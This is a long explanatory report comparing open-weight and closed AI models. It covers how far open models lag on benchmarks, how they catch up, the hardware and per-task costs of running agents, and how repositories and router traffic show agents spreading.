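Private tests can also exaggerate the lag. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a host's faulty setup can lower a model's score without anyone noticing.

The measured gap between open and closed models can depend more on the test than on the model. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, was 71 days behind on Raschka's measure. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that on WeirdML the same model only matched GPT-4, which was then more than a year old.

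The lag also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. No better open model appeared in the next 29 days, so the lag grew to 93 days. An average over every day, like Epoch AI's, includes this waiting time, while a figure for release day leaves it out.

All of these figures give the age of the closed model that open models match today, not the time open models will need to match today's leader. They also compare open models only with closed models that outsiders can test. Laboratories do not always release their best models, so open models may trail the best unreleased ones by more than these figures show.

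Researchers disagree about whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's estimate has fallen from the six to ten months it measured for open models released between January and September 2025. Epoch AI's average has risen to four months, from three months for January 2023 to October 2025. The WeirdML developers found that the gap was smallest when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

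### Converting task length into months

Time horizons allow a direct conversion between the length of tasks that models can complete and the lag in months. Suppose the horizon of the best closed models doubles every T months, and is now R times that of the best open model. Closed models were at the open model's level log₂(R) doublings ago, so:

lag = T × log₂(R)

If closed models can do tasks twice as long as open models can, the lag is one doubling time, and if they can do tasks four times as long, it is two. Mozilla's figures give a ratio (R) of 1.74 and a doubling time (T) of 5.5 months, so the lag is 5.5 × log₂ 1.74 = 5.5 × 0.80, or about 4.4 months. Mozilla calculated the ratio from the lag, so this does not independently confirm the lag. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, so an open model 4.4 months behind it would have one of about 7 hours.

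How much a lag matters depends on how quickly task horizons double. If closed models' horizons doubled every four months, a lag of 4.4 months would mean that they could do tasks more than twice as long as open models could. The difference in the work that open and closed agents can finish may therefore grow even if the lag stays the same.

Mozilla also estimates that open models' horizons double every 3.9 months. If both rates held, open models would gain on closed ones by about 0.075 doublings a month (1/3.9 − 1/5.5). They are 0.80 doublings behind, so they would catch up in about 11 months, in the summer of 2027.

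That forecast is fragile. If open models' horizons doubled every 4.7 months instead of every 3.9, catching up would take more than two years, and METR has probably tested too few open models to tell these two rates apart. One reader of the WeirdML developers' essay pointed out that the last Chinese model METR had tested was Kimi K2, from November 2025, with a horizon of 58 minutes. METR also can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which may make recent closed models' progress look slower than it is. If the two rates continued after 2027, open models would pull ahead, although some of the methods they use to catch up only work with a better model to learn from.

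An earlier extrapolation of this kind failed. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) fitted a line to the trend in the lag on Artificial Analysis' main index and projected that the lag would reach zero on that date. On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on the same company's Progress Index. Dborin had been cautious about the date himself, and when he repeated the analysis on 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag was almost flat at just under five months.

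### DeepSWE, a coding test in one harness

Open models have come closest to closed ones in software engineering. DeepSWE, a benchmark from the company Datacurve, has 113 tasks set in 91 active open-source projects. According to Epoch AI, Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted them to the projects, so the answers are less likely to be in models' training data. The agent works in a sandbox without internet access, and hand-written tests check how the finished program behaves. Every model attempts each task four times in the same harness, mini-SWE-agent, so the scores compare models rather than products.

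The tasks are also larger than those in older tests. Datacurve's own page, *DeepSWE*, reports that the solutions contain 5.5 times as much code as those in SWE-bench Pro, with prompts about half as long. In May 2026, the best closed model solved 70% of the tasks and the best open model 24%, but the gap nearly vanished within months.

| Leaderboard | Best open model | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|
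| May 2026 | Kimi K2.6, 24% | GPT-5.5, 70% |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2, 46% | Claude Fable 5, 70% |
| Hugging Face's autumn report | GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, both 69% | 74% |

The June figure for GLM-5.2 comes from LLM Stats (2026), a site that collects benchmark results. Datacurve revised the benchmark between May and June, and GPT-5.5's score changed from 70% to 67%, according to a copy of the leaderboard posted by theanonymousone (2026) in *DeepSWE Benchmark updated with GLM 5.2 and updated results for other models*. The margins of error are 4 to 6 points, so 69% and 70% are effectively the same.

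These results imply a lag of about three months. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, and Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which scored about the same, in July. Raschka put Kimi K3's lag at release at 95 days. The open models were also much cheaper per task.

This result calls for caution because GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 came out after Datacurve published the benchmark, so their developers had time to train for tasks of this kind. It also does not extend to all agent work. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, while DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 13% and most of the other open models scored below 10%, according to 凤凰网. V4.1 Flash is not DeepSeek's largest model, which may explain part of that gap.

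### How open models catch up

Trailing companies can learn from the leader's results and from methods that others have published. In September 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview showed that a model could improve greatly by reasoning at length before it answered, but OpenAI did not publish the full training method. DeepSeek's R1 reached several of the same benchmark thresholds 4.3 months later, and DeepSeek described its training in a paper that other developers could use.

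Developers that follow the leaders also need less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations, and that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, more than eleven times as many. Kimi K2.5 came out almost six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 on the ECI, compared with 150.0 for GPT-5. Epoch AI calls its GPT-5 estimate speculative, but even if the error were large, Kimi K2.5 would still have taken much less computation to train.

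Another route is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many prompts and trains its own model on the replies. For agent work, the most useful replies would be whole runs, including the tool requests and the reasoning behind them. Many people in the industry believe that Chinese laboratories made much of their progress this way, according to Tom's Hardware, but several of those laboratories deny it. Ars Technica's *Meta pitches another reboot of its struggling AI strategy* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied the US government for help against large-scale distillation. Both companies have a commercial interest in the dispute, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much of an open model's ability came from a competitor's outputs.

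Distillation probably spreads some abilities better than others. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models and could not manage the hardest stages of an attack, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The article suggests that distillation may explain this result. One plausible reason is that closed models often refuse to write attacks, so a model trained on their outputs has few examples to learn from.

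Chinese developers have rented access to advanced Nvidia processors in data centres elsewhere in Asia. This lets them train large models on chips that US export controls keep them from buying.

### What could widen the gap

The US Department of Commerce has tightened its rules on these rentals. Zhipu AI has delayed releases because it has less access to chips, according to Tom's Hardware, and DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's processors. In October, Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation. Companies also hide more of their models' reasoning, which removes some of the most useful training material. Tom's Hardware estimates that the lag could grow to as much as nine months. That is a journalist's projection, but the article cites a comparison by Epoch AI that gives it some support, putting GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5.

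Export controls do not restrict American developers of open models, so their releases limit how far the lag could grow. If Chinese progress stopped, the leading open model would be Amazon's Ergo, which was about six months behind closed models in early December. That limit holds only as long as companies such as Amazon and Meta choose to publish weights.

Meta's releases show how such a company can control the lag. Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026 as a closed model and planned to release an open version later, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026). On 10 August it released Muse Glimmer, a small open model, and promised the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. It released Muse Spark Open on 15 October, nine weeks after the promise and six months after the first closed version.

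By then Meta had launched a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, which it keeps closed. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said the company generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons, TechCentral.ie reports. Mark Zuckerberg had recently suggested that it could be dangerous if Meta's competitors kept their most powerful models secret.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters, built for coding and long agent tasks. Its licence limits commercial use, so it has open weights but is not open source. Meta gave the model extra safety training and says it met the release thresholds in the company's own risk framework. Wang expects developers in China to use it, so open weights can help other laboratories catch up, wherever they are.

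If more companies kept their best models for internal use, the published lag might shrink while the real lag grew. Benchmark tables would compare open models only with the weaker closed models on sale, and competitors could not distil the best models without being able to query them.

### Whether an equal score means an equal agent

Errors add up over a run, so two models can perform similarly on short tasks and very differently on long ones. If they couldn't recover from mistakes, models that get 99.5% and 99% of steps right would finish a 10-step task about 95% and 90% of the time, a difference that a small benchmark could easily miss. On a 300-step task, they would finish about 22% and 5% of the time. The ability to recover may not close this gap, because a model that makes more mistakes may also notice fewer of them.

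The best direct evidence comes from AISI's longer test, a simulated attack on a company network in which an agent had to complete 32 steps in sequence. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. On average it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which put it nearly seven months behind, compared with four months on the short tasks. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the leading models for cyberattacks. AISI treats this evidence as weaker than its results on short tasks because it has fewer such simulations. It also cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

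Mozilla's summary shows the same unevenness outside cybersecurity. Kimi K3 scored 88.3 against 88.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, and 81.2 against 86.6 for Claude Fable 5 on FrontierSWE. The current version of FrontierSWE gives an agent up to 20 hours per task, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*, so open models can do some long coding work. But many of the scores in Mozilla's comparison come from the companies that make the models.

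The gap is larger on professional office work, where Claude Fable 5 leads Kimi K3 by 92 points on a rating scale like the one used in chess. Under the usual formula, graders would prefer Claude's work about 63% of the time. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 89% of the time at finding several facts scattered through a million-token prompt, compared with 41% for DeepSeek's V4-Pro. A long run can fill an agent's prompt with old tool results, so weakness at finding facts in long prompts could matter more to an agent than to a chatbot.

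The WeirdML developers speculate that the gap in real work is even larger than their private tests show, because closed companies have more business customers and learn from how those customers use the models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) are more positive about open models in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*. They judge GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast, whereas they say nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work.

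These views are compatible if people supervise the agents. One programmer who commented on the WeirdML essay uses both Claude Opus 4.6 and a small open Qwen model, and sometimes prefers the Qwen model because its limits force him to keep understanding the code. A model several months behind may be good enough for work that a skilled person checks at every stage, but the same lag may determine whether an agent finishes a task that runs overnight unsupervised.

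## What does it cost to run a capable agent?

Anyone can download the best open models, which trailed the closed leaders by about three months in early December on Raschka's measure. Few people can run them at home, because the largest need a server that costs well over $100,000. Most individuals and small firms pay a company to run the model for them. One long task run this way can cost from under a dollar to more than $40.

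### The memory that Kimi K3 needs

To produce text at a useful speed, a computer has to hold a model's weights in the memory of its accelerators, the processors that do the calculations. Kimi K3 has about 2.8 trillion weights. At 4 bits, or half a byte, for each weight:

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has 32 gigabytes of memory, so K3's weights alone would fill 44 of them. People often shrink a model for home use by rounding its weights to 4 bits, but Moonshot already publishes K3 in a 4-bit format. Shrinking it more would mean rounding further, which usually reduces accuracy.

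K3 uses only 16 of its 896 groups of weights, called experts, for each token. This greatly reduces the computation but not the memory needed, because the next token may use different experts.

vLLM's *Kimi K3*, a guide from the makers of a popular open program for serving models, gives a minimum of eight Nvidia GB300 accelerators, and several machines for real traffic. Moonshot recommends 64 or more, according to Pipeshift's *How to Use and Deploy Kimi K3*. Accelerators cost tens of thousands of dollars each, as Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) notes, so eight come to well over $100,000 before the rest of the server. The server also needs room for the text its agents are working on. One vLLM setup for 48 simultaneous requests reserves another 2.4 terabytes of ordinary memory for text it may reuse.

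Hobbyists have some ways to run large models on their own machines. Wallstreetcn's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业* (2026), an account of Hugging Face's summer report, describes versions of K3 in a file format for local use and developers who link several consumer machines to run very large models. Hobbyists still need enough memory to hold the model, and an agent that calls it hundreds of times would probably run slowly on such a setup.

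### What fits on a server, a graphics card or a laptop

In September, Mozilla compared the best open models for each kind of hardware using Artificial Analysis' index. The best model that runs on a single server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that runs on a single graphics card scored 23 points below. The best open model on any hardware was then three points behind the closed leader, so most of these gaps came from hardware limits.

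The table shows how much memory the weights of some open models would take at 4 bits each. Real files are somewhat larger.

| Model | Weights | Memory at 4 bits | Smallest practical hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | Eight of the newest accelerators |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552 billion | 276 GB | One server |
| Gemma 4 31B, from Google | 31 billion | 16 GB | One 24 GB graphics card |
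| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, from Alibaba | 35 billion | 18 GB | One graphics card or a laptop with ample memory |

A laptop can run mostly the same small models as a graphics card, but more slowly. According to Neoteric (2026), a blog on local AI, the Qwen model takes up 22 GB of a laptop's unified memory, which the main processor and the graphics processor share. Meta's Muse Glimmer, with about 30 billion weights, fits in under 20 GB when compressed.

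Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models running on one top gaming graphics card, which then cost under $2,500, could match the best closed models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real lag might be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks.

Newer evidence is mixed on how far models that run on a single graphics card trail the best models. Intelligibberish (2026), another blog, reported in May that Qwen 3.6 27B runs on a card with 24 GB of memory and scores 77.2% on SWE-bench. Claude Opus 4.5, which is about five months older, scored about the same in mini-SWE-agent. However, SWE-bench's questions are public, which may inflate Qwen's score. In a talk that AI Engineer (2026) summarises, Ahmad Osman forecast that models running on an RTX 5090 would not match GLM-5.2, a large open model from mid-2026, until late 2027.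 That is a lag of about 18 months, on top of GLM-5.2's own lag behind closed models. Osman calls his forecast conservative.

### Why a long run uses so many tokens

People who cannot host a model pay by the token, and agents use far more tokens than chatbots because the model rereads the whole history at every step. Suppose a run makes N calls to the model, starts with a prompt of P tokens, and adds A tokens to the history with each call. The total input is:

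N × P + A × N(N − 1)/2

The second term grows with the square of N, so doubling the number of calls almost quadruples the reading cost.

In an illustrative run of 200 model calls, the starting prompt is 20,000 tokens long and holds the instructions, tool descriptions and request. Each call adds 1,500 tokens, 500 written by the model and 1,000 returned by a tool. Real runs vary widely. The finished history is about 320,000 tokens long, of which the model wrote 100,000. Because each call rereads the history so far, the model reads 33.85 million tokens in total, about 106 times the length of the finished history.

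Companies reduce this cost by caching, which means storing text they have already processed and charging less when an agent sends it again. Franzen (2026) reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* that DeepSeek charges a fiftieth of its normal input price for cached text. For its newest models, OpenAI charges a twentieth. Moonshot says that more than 90% of the input in coding work on its own servers comes from the cache.

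### One run on a closed and an open model

The table shows the cost of the 200-call run with 90% of the input cached and with none of it cached. OpenAI's prices come from Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6.2 Astra und Sol*, and DeepSeek's are off-peak rates.

| | GPT-6.2 Astra (closed) | GPT-6.2 Sol (closed) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input, per million tokens | $8 | $2 | $0.15 |
| Cached input, per million tokens | $0.40 | $0.10 | $0.003 |
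| Output, per million tokens | $40 | $10 | $0.60 |
| **Whole run, 90% cached** | **$43.27** | **$10.82** | **$0.66** |
| Whole run, nothing cached | $274.80 | $68.70 | $5.14 |

Input accounts for about 90% of the cost on every model. On Astra, the new input costs $27.08, the cached input $12.19 and the output $4. The run costs about 65 times as much on Astra as on DeepSeek's model. DeepSeek doubles its rates at peak hours, which halves that ratio.

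The two models are not equally capable, however. The previous Astra scored 57 on the index that Artificial Analysis (2026) released in October. Tom's Hardware's *Deepseek's latest AI model is smarter than ever* gives the updated V4.1 Flash a score of 45 and warns that it often makes things up. The calculation also assumes that both models need the same 200 calls.

Open models are not always cheap. ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) lists Kimi K3.1 Pro at $2 for input and $10 for output, the same as GPT-6.2 Sol. Kimi K3 costs more than Sol, at $3 and $15.

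A persistent agent costs money even when it is idle. OpenClaw runs a check every half hour, or about 1,440 a month. If each check sends 20,000 tokens and the cache expires between checks, the checks alone cost about $230 a month on Astra and between $4 and $9 on V4.1 Flash.

### Prices per token in 2026

The price of a fixed level of ability has fallen steeply. Mozilla found that the lowest price of a model as good as GPT-4 has fallen about sixtyfold in 45 months, or roughly threefold each year. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found a drop of more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025.

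The price of the best available model has followed a different trend. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it charged 2.5 times as much per token as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *GPT-6 Astra vs GPT-5.6 Sol* (Popular AI, 2026). Prices have since both risen and fallen.

| Date | Change in list price |
|---|---|
| 16 August | DeepSeek raises output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, the first rise for an open model in Mozilla's records |
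| By mid-October | OpenAI charges $2 and $10 for GPT-6.1 Sol, half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol |
| 9 November | Anthropic charges $8 and $40 for Claude Fable 5.2, down from $10 and $50 for Fable 5.1 |
| 17 November | OpenAI makes the same cut for GPT-6.2 Astra, and lowers the cached price from $1 to $0.40 |
| After 30 November | Google doubles the price of Gemini 4 Carbon, from $2 and $10 to $4 and $20 |

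The Anthropic figures come from Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, and the Google ones from TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). OpenAI's cut to the cached price saves more on long agent runs than the headline 20% suggests. The 200-call run would have cost $69 at the old rates, so the new rates save 37%.

Renting an open model carries some of the risks of renting a closed one, because the host can change prices or swap the model. TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026) reports that in September DeepSeek began sending requests for its larger V4 Pro to V4.1 Flash. V4 Pro's weights are public, so customers who want it can look for another host.

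### Prices per completed task

A lower price per token does not guarantee a cheaper task, because models use very different numbers of tokens for the same work. Journal du Net's *Anthropic vs OpenAI* tested this in October with three pairs of models from the two companies, and two of the pairs had identical list prices. Each model did four office and coding jobs three times, such as fixing a bug and extracting data from 20 invoices. The cost of the same job differed by up to a factor of eight, and list prices were a poor guide to it.

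Companies have started to compete on the cost of completing a task. DeepSeek's 17 October update did not change its token prices, and Exame reports that the promised saving depends on the model using fewer tokens. *DeepSeek unveils faster, cheaper AI model, with improved performance*, in the Chinese state-run Global Times, puts DeepSeek's cost per coding task at about $0.20. OpenAI claims a larger change on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work. According to company figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra beat its predecessor at less than a third of the cost, although its token prices had fallen by only a fifth. It also beat Claude Fable 5.2 at about 5% of the cost, although the two have the same input and output prices. OpenAI ran Claude at its highest effort setting and Astra at a lower one, which probably explains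 part of that gap.

Newer models can also cost more per task. On an earlier round of the same benchmark, Claude Fable 5 cost $15.70 per task and passed 22% of tasks, while the older GPT-5.5 cost $3.80 and passed 24%, according to BestHub's *Claude Fable 5 Scores Zero on ALE’s Hardest Tier*. Dividing cost by pass rate gives about $71 per completed task for Fable 5 and $16 for GPT-5.5.

That division leaves out the person who checks the work. If an attempt costs c, checking it costs h, and the agent succeeds with probability p, then repeating the task until it succeeds costs on average:

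(c + h) / p

Suppose Astra succeeds on 80% of tasks like the 200-call run and V4.1 Flash on 40%. If checking is free, a finished task costs about $54 on Astra and $1.65 on V4.1 Flash. If each check takes $60 of someone's time, it costs about $129 on Astra and $152 on V4.1 Flash. V4.1 Flash is cheaper only if a check costs less than about $42. When a program can test the result, as in much coding work, checking costs less, which favours cheap open models.

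### Who can run one today

An individual can run a small open model at home on hardware that many gamers already own, but the agent will be weaker. To get a stronger one, the same person can connect a free harness to a hosted model. Several closed assistants cost $20 a month, which would pay for about 30 of the 200-call runs on V4.1 Flash but less than half of one on Astra. A subscription to a closed assistant may still be the better deal for a light user because it requires no setup.

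A small firm can justify buying a server only if it has a great deal of work for it. A $400,000 server that lasts four years costs $100,000 a year before electricity and staff. That would buy about 2,300 of the long runs a year on Astra, 9,200 on GPT-6.2 Sol, or 150,000 (more than 400 a day) on V4.1 Flash. Most small firms will therefore rent, unless they have to keep their data on their own machines. In Mozilla's survey, 27% of developers named high infrastructure or computing costs as an obstacle to using open models, more than named any other.

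Firms of any size can also split their work between models. Axios reports that companies increasingly send routine jobs to cheap open models and save premium models for hard problems. If a firm sent nine of every ten runs to V4.1 Flash and the tenth to Astra, its average run would cost about $5.

Large organisations can use their own accelerators enough to recover their cost. The payments company Stripe cut its costs by 73% after moving to open models on vLLM, according to UC Today's *Mozilla Report*. It handles 50 million requests a day on a third of the graphics processors it used before. Stripe evidently already had many processors, so some of the saving probably came from better serving software.

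## What do code repositories and model traffic show about the spread?

Free harnesses and cheap hosted models make agents easy to get, but nobody has a direct count of how many people use them. Researchers rely instead on GitHub stars, contributions to agent projects, software that depends on those projects, code that agents wrote, and the amount of text that models process. Requests to a model are better evidence of use than stars, which take one click, because a request means somebody is running software and usually paying for it.

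### Stars measure attention

The stars behind a boom like AutoGPT's in April 2023 may not all reflect ordinary interest. Zhang and colleagues, a team based mainly at Cisco, examined 808,042 stars on their 15 frameworks for unusual patterns. They flagged a star if at least two of three things were true:

- The account was no more than seven days old.
- Its profile was blank.
- The project received 50 or more stars in the same hour.

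One analysis flagged 27.7% of the stars on Langflow (a visual tool for building agents), 16.8% of those on AutoGPT and 5.9% of those on OpenAI's Agents SDK. It treats anything under 5% as normal for GitHub.

A flagged star may be genuine. About 61% of AutoGPT's stars arrived in these busy hours, up to 1,231 in a single hour, so the test flagged anyone with a blank profile who starred it then. Langflow never received more than 117 stars in an hour, but most of its flagged stars came from accounts created the same day they starred it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that news of IBM's plan to buy Langflow's parent company drew new users, though they cannot rule out a coordinated campaign.

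Even without the stars flagged as fake, AutoGPT would have about 152,000, more than any other framework in the study. Fake stars are therefore a smaller problem than the fact that stars are weak evidence of use.

### Contributors and dependent projects

People who submit a change to a project have usually run the software and found something worth fixing. Zhang and colleagues divide the number of contributors by the number of stars to gauge how much of the interest in a project leads to contributions. The table shows their March 2026 figures alongside Wang, Xu and colleagues' count of the public projects that depended on each framework in July 2025.

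| Framework | Stars | Contributors | Contributors per 1,000 stars | Dependent projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT | 182,405 | 1,716 | 9.4 | Not studied |
| Langflow | 146,655 | 707 | 4.8 | Not studied |
| LangChain | 130,000 | 5,362 | 41.2 | 272,000 |
| MetaGPT | 65,424 | 257 | 3.9 | 119 |
| AutoGen | 55,842 | 869 | 15.6 | 3,900 |
| CrewAI | 46,105 | 645 | 14.0 | 17,200 |
| LangGraph | 26,295 | 607 | 23.1 | 33,400 |
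| Pydantic AI | 15,950 | 675 | 42.3 | Not studied |

The abstract of the Cisco-led study gives AutoGPT fewer than 9 contributors per 1,000 stars, but its table gives 9.4. Both figures are misleadingly low, mainly because AutoGPT had so many stars. It had the second-largest number of contributors of the 15 frameworks.

Zhang and colleagues tracked whether people who contributed in a project's first 180 days came back. Within a year, about 45% of LangChain's early contributors had made another change, compared with less than 35% of AutoGPT's. Microsoft's Agent Framework had the highest rate, at 69%, but 58% of its early contributors appeared to work for Microsoft, so coming back was probably part of their job.

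Contributor counts leave out companies that use a framework without sending changes back, and many companies keep private copies. Dependent projects are better evidence of use because their developers have built something on the framework. In July 2025, MetaGPT had almost three times as many stars as LangGraph, but LangGraph had about 280 times as many dependent projects.

Wang, Xu and colleagues also searched 1,575 agent projects on GitHub for ten leading frameworks. LangChain appeared in 105 projects, LangGraph in 26 and MetaGPT in two. The ten frameworks appeared 199 times in total, so the search found them in at most 13% of the projects. This suggests that most agent developers were writing their own loops or using less common software, although the search may have missed some uses.

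The same study reports that 96% of the projects in the most-starred quarter, or about 378 projects, combined two or more agent frameworks. That would mean more than 750 uses, but its table shows only 199. Both figures can be right only if many of the uses were of frameworks outside the ten.

### Four traces of agent-written code

*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) searched more than 180 million code repositories for work done by agents. It used snapshots from December 2024, October 2025 and April 2026 of World of Code, an archive of public projects from GitHub and similar sites. It looked for four kinds of trace, shown here with examples from the December 2024 snapshot.

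| Trace | Example | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account | OpenHands | 7,972 commits |
| A signature in the commit message | "Generated by Replit" | 385,668 commits |
| A label added to the developer's name | "(aider)", from the open coding agent Aider | 25,215 commits by 355 developers |
| A configuration file in the project | Instructions for GitHub Copilot | 92,276 projects, with a Copilot trace in under 0.5% of commits |

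Most adoption studies identify agents' work only by the agents' own accounts. That method found 28,154 Claude Code commits in the October 2025 snapshot. Also searching commit messages for agents' signatures raised the total to 850,157, about 30 times as many, and moved Claude Code from fifth place among agents to second, behind Copilot's coding agent.

The exact multiple is uncertain. Khosravani and Mockus checked samples by hand and found that every match on an agent's account was correct, but only 75% of the signature matches in the October 2025 data were. That sample covered several agents, but if Claude Code's signature matches were equally unreliable, the undercount would still be more than twentyfold. The undercount could also be larger, because developers can use Claude Code without leaving a trace, so the search misses some of its work.

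Counts of configuration files can overstate adoption. The April 2026 snapshot held 888,177 Claude configuration files, counting each revision separately, but they came from only 21,078 projects, and one project had 5,820 distinct versions. About 64% of those projects also had commits bearing Claude's name. The census probably overstates Codex's presence because it assigns AGENTS.md files to Codex, although other harnesses read the same format.

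### How fast agent-written code grew

Identifiable commits by agents rose from about 75,000 in December 2024 to more than 320,000 a month, but Khosravani and Mockus date the second number inconsistently. A figure caption puts it in mid-2025, while the main text describes it as the peak between December 2025 and March 2026. Agent commits either quadrupled in about six months and then levelled off, if the caption is right, or doubled roughly every six or seven months, if the text is right.

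The text is more likely to be right because the abstract also links the figure to the April 2026 snapshot. The monthly numbers are approximate in any case. The agents in the census made about 1.77 million commits in the five months to April 2026, and the average of about 355,000 a month is higher than the stated peak.

Some of the growth comes from each snapshot covering more projects than the last. This affects shares less. In projects with at least one agent commit, agents made 1.6% of commits in December 2025 and 6.7% in March 2026, excluding conventional bots. The share across all public projects would be lower.

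A count of adopting projects also combines new projects that start with an agent and established projects that add one later. In a sample of 100 projects with Copilot instructions, one cluster had added them within six days of starting and another had added them years later. Of 28 projects using OpenHands, 19 had begun using it within 30 days of their creation. Some of these new projects may be experiments that an agent helped to start, which are much weaker evidence of spread than an established team changing how it works.

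Closed products made most of the 1.77 million identifiable commits in the April 2026 snapshot, a total that excludes Copilot. Claude Code made half of them. Aider and OpenHands, the two open harnesses with substantial numbers, made about one in eight. The census did not cover opencode or OpenClaw, so the open share could be higher.

### Commits and pull requests show different agents

Researchers can also find agents through pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a project's maintainers can review before accepting. The AIDev dataset, which Khosravani and Mockus compare with their own, contains 932,791 pull requests by five agents between December 2024 and July 2025. Counting pull requests ranks the agents in almost the opposite order from counting commits. The commit counts come from the October 2025 snapshot.

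| Agent | Pull requests in AIDev | Commits in the census |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 814,522 | 843 |
| GitHub Copilot | 50,447 | 1,127,201 |
| Cursor | 32,941 | 0 |
| Devin | 29,744 | 215,998 |
| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 |

The difference comes from how developers use the agents. Codex and Cursor often work in the cloud and submit a pull request when they finish. Many projects then merge its changes into one commit, which erases the agent's name from the project's history. Claude Code usually works on a developer's machine and commits directly, so its name stays in the history.

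The methods find different projects even over the same period. Commits identified 7,102 projects that used Claude Code, and AIDev missed 79% of them. AIDev found Codex in 84,704 projects, but commits revealed only 37 of those. A survey that used only one method could conclude that Codex or Claude Code had barely spread, depending on the method.

Agents and people also do different kinds of work. AIDev classed 43% of agents' pull requests as new features, compared with 29% of people's. In the commits, agents fixed bugs more often than people did in the same projects. For Devin, which appears in both records, new features made up 45% of classified pull requests but 21% of commits, while bug fixes made up 27% and 46% respectively. The differences between the two records therefore seem to come mostly from how people use an agent and how researchers detect it.

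Neither code repositories nor model traffic shows how much an agent did alone. Commits can be identical whether a developer approved every edit or left an agent running overnight. Both also leave out private code, where most companies do their work.

### What model routers count

Model traffic shows agents in use, including those that never write code. Some developers send their requests through a router, a service that gives them one connection to models from many companies. OpenRouter and AI Gateway, a router from the web hosting company Vercel, both publish figures on the tokens that pass through them.

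Model traffic comes from both chatbots and agents. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* reported in May 2026 that agent work made up 59% of the gateway's tokens, twice the share of six months earlier. The number of people using agents may not have doubled, because one busy developer's long agent runs can use more tokens than thousands of people do by asking a chatbot questions.

Open models from China had 1.2% of OpenRouter's traffic in late 2024. *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* (Shah, 2025) reports that their share averaged 13% over 2025 and peaked at nearly 30%. Mozilla found that by August 2026, eight of the top ten models by tokens had open weights, and Chinese developers had built seven of those eight. DeepSeek overtook Google in weekly requests that month, ending Google's 51-week lead.

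Vercel's figures show an even faster change, though the published numbers disagree about where it began.

| Month | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 7% or 10% | Not reported |
| April 2026 | 11% or 13% | Under 4% |
| June 2026 | 29% | Under 4% |
| July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% |
| August 2026 | 56% | 14% |
| September 2026 | 71% | About 23% |

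The September figures come from Banyan Hill, an investor newsletter that draws on Vercel's data. It gives 7% for December, while TechRadar's *AI models are becoming outdated at record speed* gives 10%. For April, Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reported 11%, and TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, published two months later, gave 13%. Vercel warns that it may revise earlier months when it changes its method, which may explain the differences, but they hardly affect the trend.

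### Why most tokens bring in little of the money

In September, open models processed 71% of the tokens for about 23% of the spending, so the average token from a closed model cost about eight times as much as one from an open model. Vercel values every request at the developer's list price, so the spending share doesn't reflect any discounts.

The average price per token fell in July because customers chose cheaper models. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that tokens rose by 59% that month and spending by 37%. Vercel calculates that the average price would have stayed about the same if customers had kept June's mix of models. DeepSeek's share of tokens grew from less than 1% in April to a quarter in July, largely through consumer products such as personal assistants, where its share more than tripled in a month.

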